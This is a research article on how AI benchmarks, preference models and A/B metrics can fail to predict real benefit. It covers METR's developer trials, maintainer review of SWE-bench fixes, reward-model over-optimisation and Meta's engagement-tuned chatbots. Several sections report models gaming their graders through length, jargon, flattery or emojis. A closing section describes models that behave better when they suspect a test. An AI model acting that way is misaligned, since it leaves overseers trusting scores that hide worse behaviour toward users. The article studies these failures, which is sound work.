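Many programmers want working code more than a lesson, so the time a task takes is a more suitable outcome for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured task time from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

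Benchmarks had suggested otherwise. Without human help, the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but both estimates are speed-ups, whereas the first trial's estimate was a slowdown.

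METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

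Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the experiment will find a saving of 5%, although the saving on all ten is

(6 × 5% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 27%

Random assignment doesn't correct this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. One participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had already held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The original 19% may therefore overstate the slowdown in those developers' work as a whole.

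The size of the bias is hard to estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial, in which the overall speed-up was about 6%. Giving more weight to the kinds of task and developer that gained most raised the estimate to about 20%, but this figure relies on values deliberately chosen to make it high. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that the newer models do speed developers up materially.

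METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, compared two AI models without asking anyone to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A company has to make a similar comparison at launch, between what users achieve with the new version and with the current one. However, the pilot covers only one task, and its result is unusually easy to measure.

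### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark can also overrate a model by checking too little of its work. SWE-bench Verified runs automated tests on a model's code, whereas on a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change (a pull request) and decides whether to merge it.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed human changes that the projects had already merged, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

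Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, some because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written.

The gap matters for comparisons because it differs between models. 61 of GPT-5's changes passed and 60 of Claude Opus 4's did, but the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, and the number of changes that passed rose only to 63. A company that looked only at the test results would have seen little reason to release Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

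METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also had to review old issues without their usual automated checks. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

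Tests can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI warns that this may happen when tests are written for one particular fix, although METR found it for only one of the 27 issues it checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training, and recommends another benchmark.

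Models have advanced a great deal since these reviews. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One response is to grade models on actual work. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed all the tasks that one researcher tried to hand over.

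A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. These scores describe models working alone. An employee may save a day by using a model if they can fix the missing third of its work in an hour, but may lose a day if they can't tell what is missing.

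### From faster work to more valuable work

Time saved on a task is itself a proxy for the value of the work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for three questions about value. People may use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that matter little. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise take a week, without improving the project much.

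Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both claims were exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

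The 2025 slowdown means that a company can't validate an assistant by asking people whether it saved them time. But it doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every self-report today. It was measured in only 16 people using much weaker models, and developers may have since become better at judging what AI does for them.

Gains also shrink in records of finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. App downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, so users of the apps might see no effect. A team that used lines of code as its launch metric would measure an effect six times as large as the one on releases.

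*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, in data from 718 companies, that after companies adopted AI coding agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Writing code faster had moved the delay to reviewers. A better agent would help here if its code needed less checking, but a benchmark's pass rate hardly reflects how much checking code needs.

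### What the person adds and loses

In all three fields, benchmarks give the model a complete question and score only its reply. A person using an assistant has to know what to ask, include the relevant details, understand the reply, notice its mistakes and act on it. If any of these steps goes badly, the person may get little benefit even from a model that scores well.

In the medical example, a company would have the least to gain from improving how often the models name a relevant condition on their own. Raising that rate from 94.9% to 99%, with nothing else changed, would have increased the share of users who named one by about 1.5 percentage points. If users had instead kept 60% of the relevant suggestions rather than 50%, that share would have risen by about 7 points.

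Companies also usually run benchmarks through a developer interface rather than the chatbot people use, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the scores may not hold for the chatbot.

A large difference between two models' benchmark scores probably still predicts which one will help people more. In METR's trials, assistants went from slowing work down to speeding it up after a period of large gains in capability, and Fable 5 helped people more than an older model did. But the size of the difference in scores is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

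### Testing the model and the person together

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer.

When a model is scored the usual way, by having it reply with a single letter, its score differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer in its own words cut the difference to 10 points. Across individual questions, the correlation between this second score and users' accuracy was only about 0.45. If users had matched the model's accuracy on each question, the correlation would have been about 0.9, even with the noise from having few answers per question.

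GPT-4o beat the small model by 25 points when each worked alone. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. A company might reasonably reject the cheaper model based on the 25-point gap but choose it based on the smaller gaps with users.

Users lowered the models' accuracy on some questions and raised it on others. Only 34% of conversations matched the benchmark's setup, with the user copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, most had never received the correct answer, often because they had left out a detail or asked something slightly different. Users of the weaker model did better than the model alone on 44% of questions, partly because they noticed its mistakes, and worse on 39%.

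Chang and colleagues also recorded what happened when the same person answered before and after using AI. Help from the AI corrected 54% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. For someone who gets a share *p* of questions right alone, the expected change is

0.54 × (1 − *p*) − 0.10 × *p*

With the assistant, a person who would get half the answers right on their own gains 22 percentage points, while someone who would get 90% right loses about 4. The break-even point is about 84%. This assumes that experts and beginners accept and reject advice at the same rates, which is unlikely. Still, the calculation gives one reason an assistant could help novices while adding little for experts, as it did for the experienced developers in METR's 2025 study.

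The researchers then trained a model to imitate their participants. Its results on new questions correlated with those of real users at 0.63 to 0.65. For the small model, this was barely better than the 0.61 from testing it without any user, so simulation may not yet always be worth the extra work.

ChatBench measures what people achieve while the assistant is available. The practice scores in the Turkish schools were also measured with the assistant available, and they rose with the version that lowered exam results. ChatBench participants answered questions they had not chosen, for a few cents each. Chang and colleagues compare ChatBench scores with people's answers in the same study, but do not test whether a model that scores well leaves its users with more knowledge or better decisions afterwards.

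The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, or ImpactBench, assesses an assistant's likely effect on the user rather than just its answer. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour that experts or earlier research consider good or bad for people. For example, the benchmark counts helping a student reason towards a solution as good and simply completing the task as bad. A language model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation, and an LLM judge decides whether the behaviour occurred.

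In 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour than in being helpful. Their ranking changed with the weights given to different subjects, so a company could choose weights that favour its own model.

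To check the judge, the researchers compared it with the majority view of human experts, who agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If half of the verdicts would have matched by chance, the agreement beyond chance is

(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

This is reasonable evidence that the judge recognises the behaviours, but no evidence that they have the expected effects, because nobody in a simulated conversation can learn anything or become lonelier. ImpactBench relies on earlier studies to link behaviours to effects, and a behaviour that helped in one of those studies may not help with another model or kind of user.

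Researchers could use the Turkish trial to test part of this by running the learning metrics on both versions of the GPT-4 assistant and checking whether the tutor version scores higher, as its exam results suggest it should. One correct prediction would be weak evidence, since most teachers could have made it without a benchmark. Estimating trial-level surrogacy would require many pairs of assistants, with a benchmark score for each assistant and results from an unaided test its users took weeks later.

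## What happens to a metric once a team optimises for it?

A metric can predict outcomes well until a team starts training and choosing assistants to raise it. This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the saying to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

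Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a metric fails once a team optimises for it, and the remedy depends on the cause. The team may pick a version that scored well by chance, push the metric beyond the range where it tracked the outcome, or train a model that exploits its grader's errors.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an assistant that are all equally good, each giving an acceptable answer 70% of the time. It scores each version on a separate random sample of 1,000 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average score is therefore

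70% + 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 72.7%

The company sees a gain of 2.7 points although nothing has improved. On fresh prompts, the winner would score about 70% again.

If the versions really differ, picking the top scorer helps, but less than its score suggests. Suppose their true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.45 points. The best of 20 will then score about 3.3 points above average. Only 1 / (1 + 1.45²) ≈ 32% of the variance in scores comes from true differences, so the expected true gain is about 1.1 points. Scoring the winner again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

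A/B tests also tend to exaggerate a change's benefit when a company uses the same experiment to choose the change and to estimate its benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that the exaggeration is typically larger when the test is noisier or the launch threshold is stricter. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless changes through, but the estimated benefits of the changes that pass are more exaggerated.

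When luck inflates a measured gain, the true gain is usually smaller but still positive. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail if the metric's errors have heavier tails than the true differences, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme true differences. Among the very top scores, a higher score can then go with a worse result on the actual goal.

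### Pushing a metric too far

Suppose a company trains its assistant to score highly on a preference model, also called a *reward model*. The answers in the reward model's own training data range from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are better, so it will learn to give longer answers higher scores. The assistant may then start writing 900-word answers, whose extra length only makes them harder to read. The reward model was accurate about the answers in its training data, but none of them were that long.

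*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that behaviour can change sharply once optimisation goes beyond typical outputs, and why this is harder to foresee than a win due to luck. A team can estimate noise from the data it has, but that data may not show what happens outside its range.

Training also tends to push a model towards answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case, a legal model whose reward rose during training while its answers got worse. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a reader without legal training might well have thought the model had improved.

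### The 2022 over-optimisation study

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a GPT-3 model against the smaller reward models.

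In one method, *best-of-n sampling*, the assistant writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true score followed a simple curve:

gain in true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the assistant would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which for best-of-n equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the curve looks like this:

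| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes early. After the peak, more optimisation does harm, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then successfully predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

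Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early.

Because a model produced the "true" score, the study could not detect flaws that both models shared. Gao and colleagues also point out that the study leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. If raters like flattery, the "true" score in such an experiment would rise with the flattery.

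*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

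How far a team can safely optimise also depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score achieved with each one. The peak gain rose linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%, so the improvement is modest. The comparisons came from a large reward model, so nobody has yet confirmed the relationship with human raters.

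A decline does not always follow. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Such a score still ranks all the answers correctly, so a team can safely choose the highest-scoring one from any number of them. An error that favours one style of answer is more dangerous, even if it is smaller.

### Fifteen generations of Meta's chatbots

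Meta openly optimised its social chat model for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model, built from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

The team could not train on engagement directly, because it could measure this only after people had used a version. Instead, annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained preference models to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether users would, for example, continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team trained each new version on replies that scored well, then used reinforcement learning, and then compared it with the previous version in a seven-day A/B test. Conversations with the new version provided data for the next round.

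The tests had two main metrics. *Breadth* is how regularly the average user engaged during the week. *Depth* is how much users engaged, counting only those who engaged at all, so a version that drove away light users could raise it. The win rate in the table is how often a preference model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, on prompts from real users and on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

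| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

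Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as successes, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. That count is slightly generous because the estimate for version 8's breadth is below zero, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both metrics. Some of the gains may have come from new features rather than better conversation. For example, version 9 was the first to let users ask for images, and it gained 1.7% in breadth over text-only versions.

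Version 12, the failure described earlier, had a record win rate on user prompts, but on internal prompts the same preference model scored it below its predecessor more often than not. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chatbot to give responses that the preference model could not score reliably, and that the chatbot had fitted the user prompts too closely to do well in wider use.

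They responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and they now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Other safeguards work at earlier stages:

- The team keeps the conversations for offline evaluation separate from those for training.
- A second preference model, which reads both replies together, checks versions trained against the model that scores replies one at a time.
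- Predictions of user behaviour help select training examples but no longer serve as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.
- Staff track superficial habits such as emojis and long replies. Hiding emojis from the preference model did not stop them from multiplying in one experiment, because the chatbot copied them from earlier turns.

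The 65% limit is a rough guide at best. Applied strictly to user prompts, it would have blocked version 12, but also versions 11 and 14, which were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 better, since it was 27 points for that version and no more than 11 for any other. However, one failure is too few to set a threshold. Across the eight releases, the win rate on user prompts has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the change in depth and 0.5 with the change in breadth.

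The preference models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of that month's live-chat comparisons but only 50.0% of November's, which is chance level. A model also trained on the November data reached 62.8%. By the end of the year, a team still optimising for the September model's scores would have had little information about which responses annotators preferred.

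Meta presents the chatbots as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the paper reports no measure of users' loneliness, mood, sleep or relationships, and no A/B result beyond a week. The safeguards all serve to keep the preference model predictive of engagement, so a version that made people chat more but feel lonelier would pass them all and count as a success.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

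Companies also optimise for public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers behind the paper work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

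"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052 on Arena, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can publish the better of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high on average.

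Estimates of the real advantage differ widely. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive.

Arena also argues that private tests help companies find their best model, though "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters. After the Llama 4 launch, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. Singh and colleagues also found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related automated benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

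The rules have since changed. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) labelled a score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if more than ten versions had been in testing at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the label to any model tested anonymously before release, until it has enough new votes. Companies may still test many versions and keep the other scores private, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap on the number of versions and publication of every score. Fresh votes remove the luck from a winning score but not the advantage of tuning a model to please voters.

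### Why a launch rule needs random audits

A company that ships some changes on offline scores alone stops collecting the evidence that would show when those scores are wrong. Under Schultzberg's rule, only changes with middling scores get an A/B test, so the company never learns how its highest-scoring changes performed, even though these are the most likely to suffer from over-optimisation.

In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, large gains in the judge's score might stop leading to more resolved tickets while moderate gains still do. The remaining A/B tests, which cover only the moderate gains, would look the same as before. A team can detect the problem by A/B testing a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship without a test. If staff instead chose the changes they had doubts about, the results would not represent what the rule normally ships.

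In the earlier example, a team would need about nine audits to have an 80% chance of noticing that the score had stopped predicting anything, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The changes shipped by the rule raised resolution by 0.38 points on average, and without a predictive score that average would fall to 0.05 points, the figure for all changes. The rule shipped 14% of changes, so a team that considers 200 a year would ship about 27. If it audits one in three of those, it will probably notice the problem within a year, but if it audits one in ten, it will need more than three years.

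Audits can help during training too. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economic term "rent" for reward that a model earns without a matching gain in the true score, and reports that frequent audits reduce this rent.

### Models that suspect a test

People who rely on offline scores assume that an assistant behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. That assumption is getting weaker because models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Anthropic said in November 2026 that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

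Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 2% of sensitive prompts when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the offline cases, its score is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 6% = 2.8%

Suppose an assistant gives harmful replies 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 6% of the time when it doesn't, and users' conversations never make it suspicious. If the next version keeps both rates but suspects a test in 95% of the offline cases, its score falls to 2.2%. The company records an improvement, but users still get harmful replies 6% of the time.

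One response is to draw test prompts from real traffic, which should look less like a test than prompts written by staff. OpenAI does this when it replays users' past conversations through a new model. Meta's team refreshes its prompts regularly, removes near-duplicates, and takes no more than 3% from any one character and at least 10% from the start of a conversation. It also filters the data for privacy and safety, so the sample may leave out some conversations where a mistake would do the most harm.

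Realistic prompts do not correct a faulty grader, however. Version 12 got its record win rate on prompts from real users.
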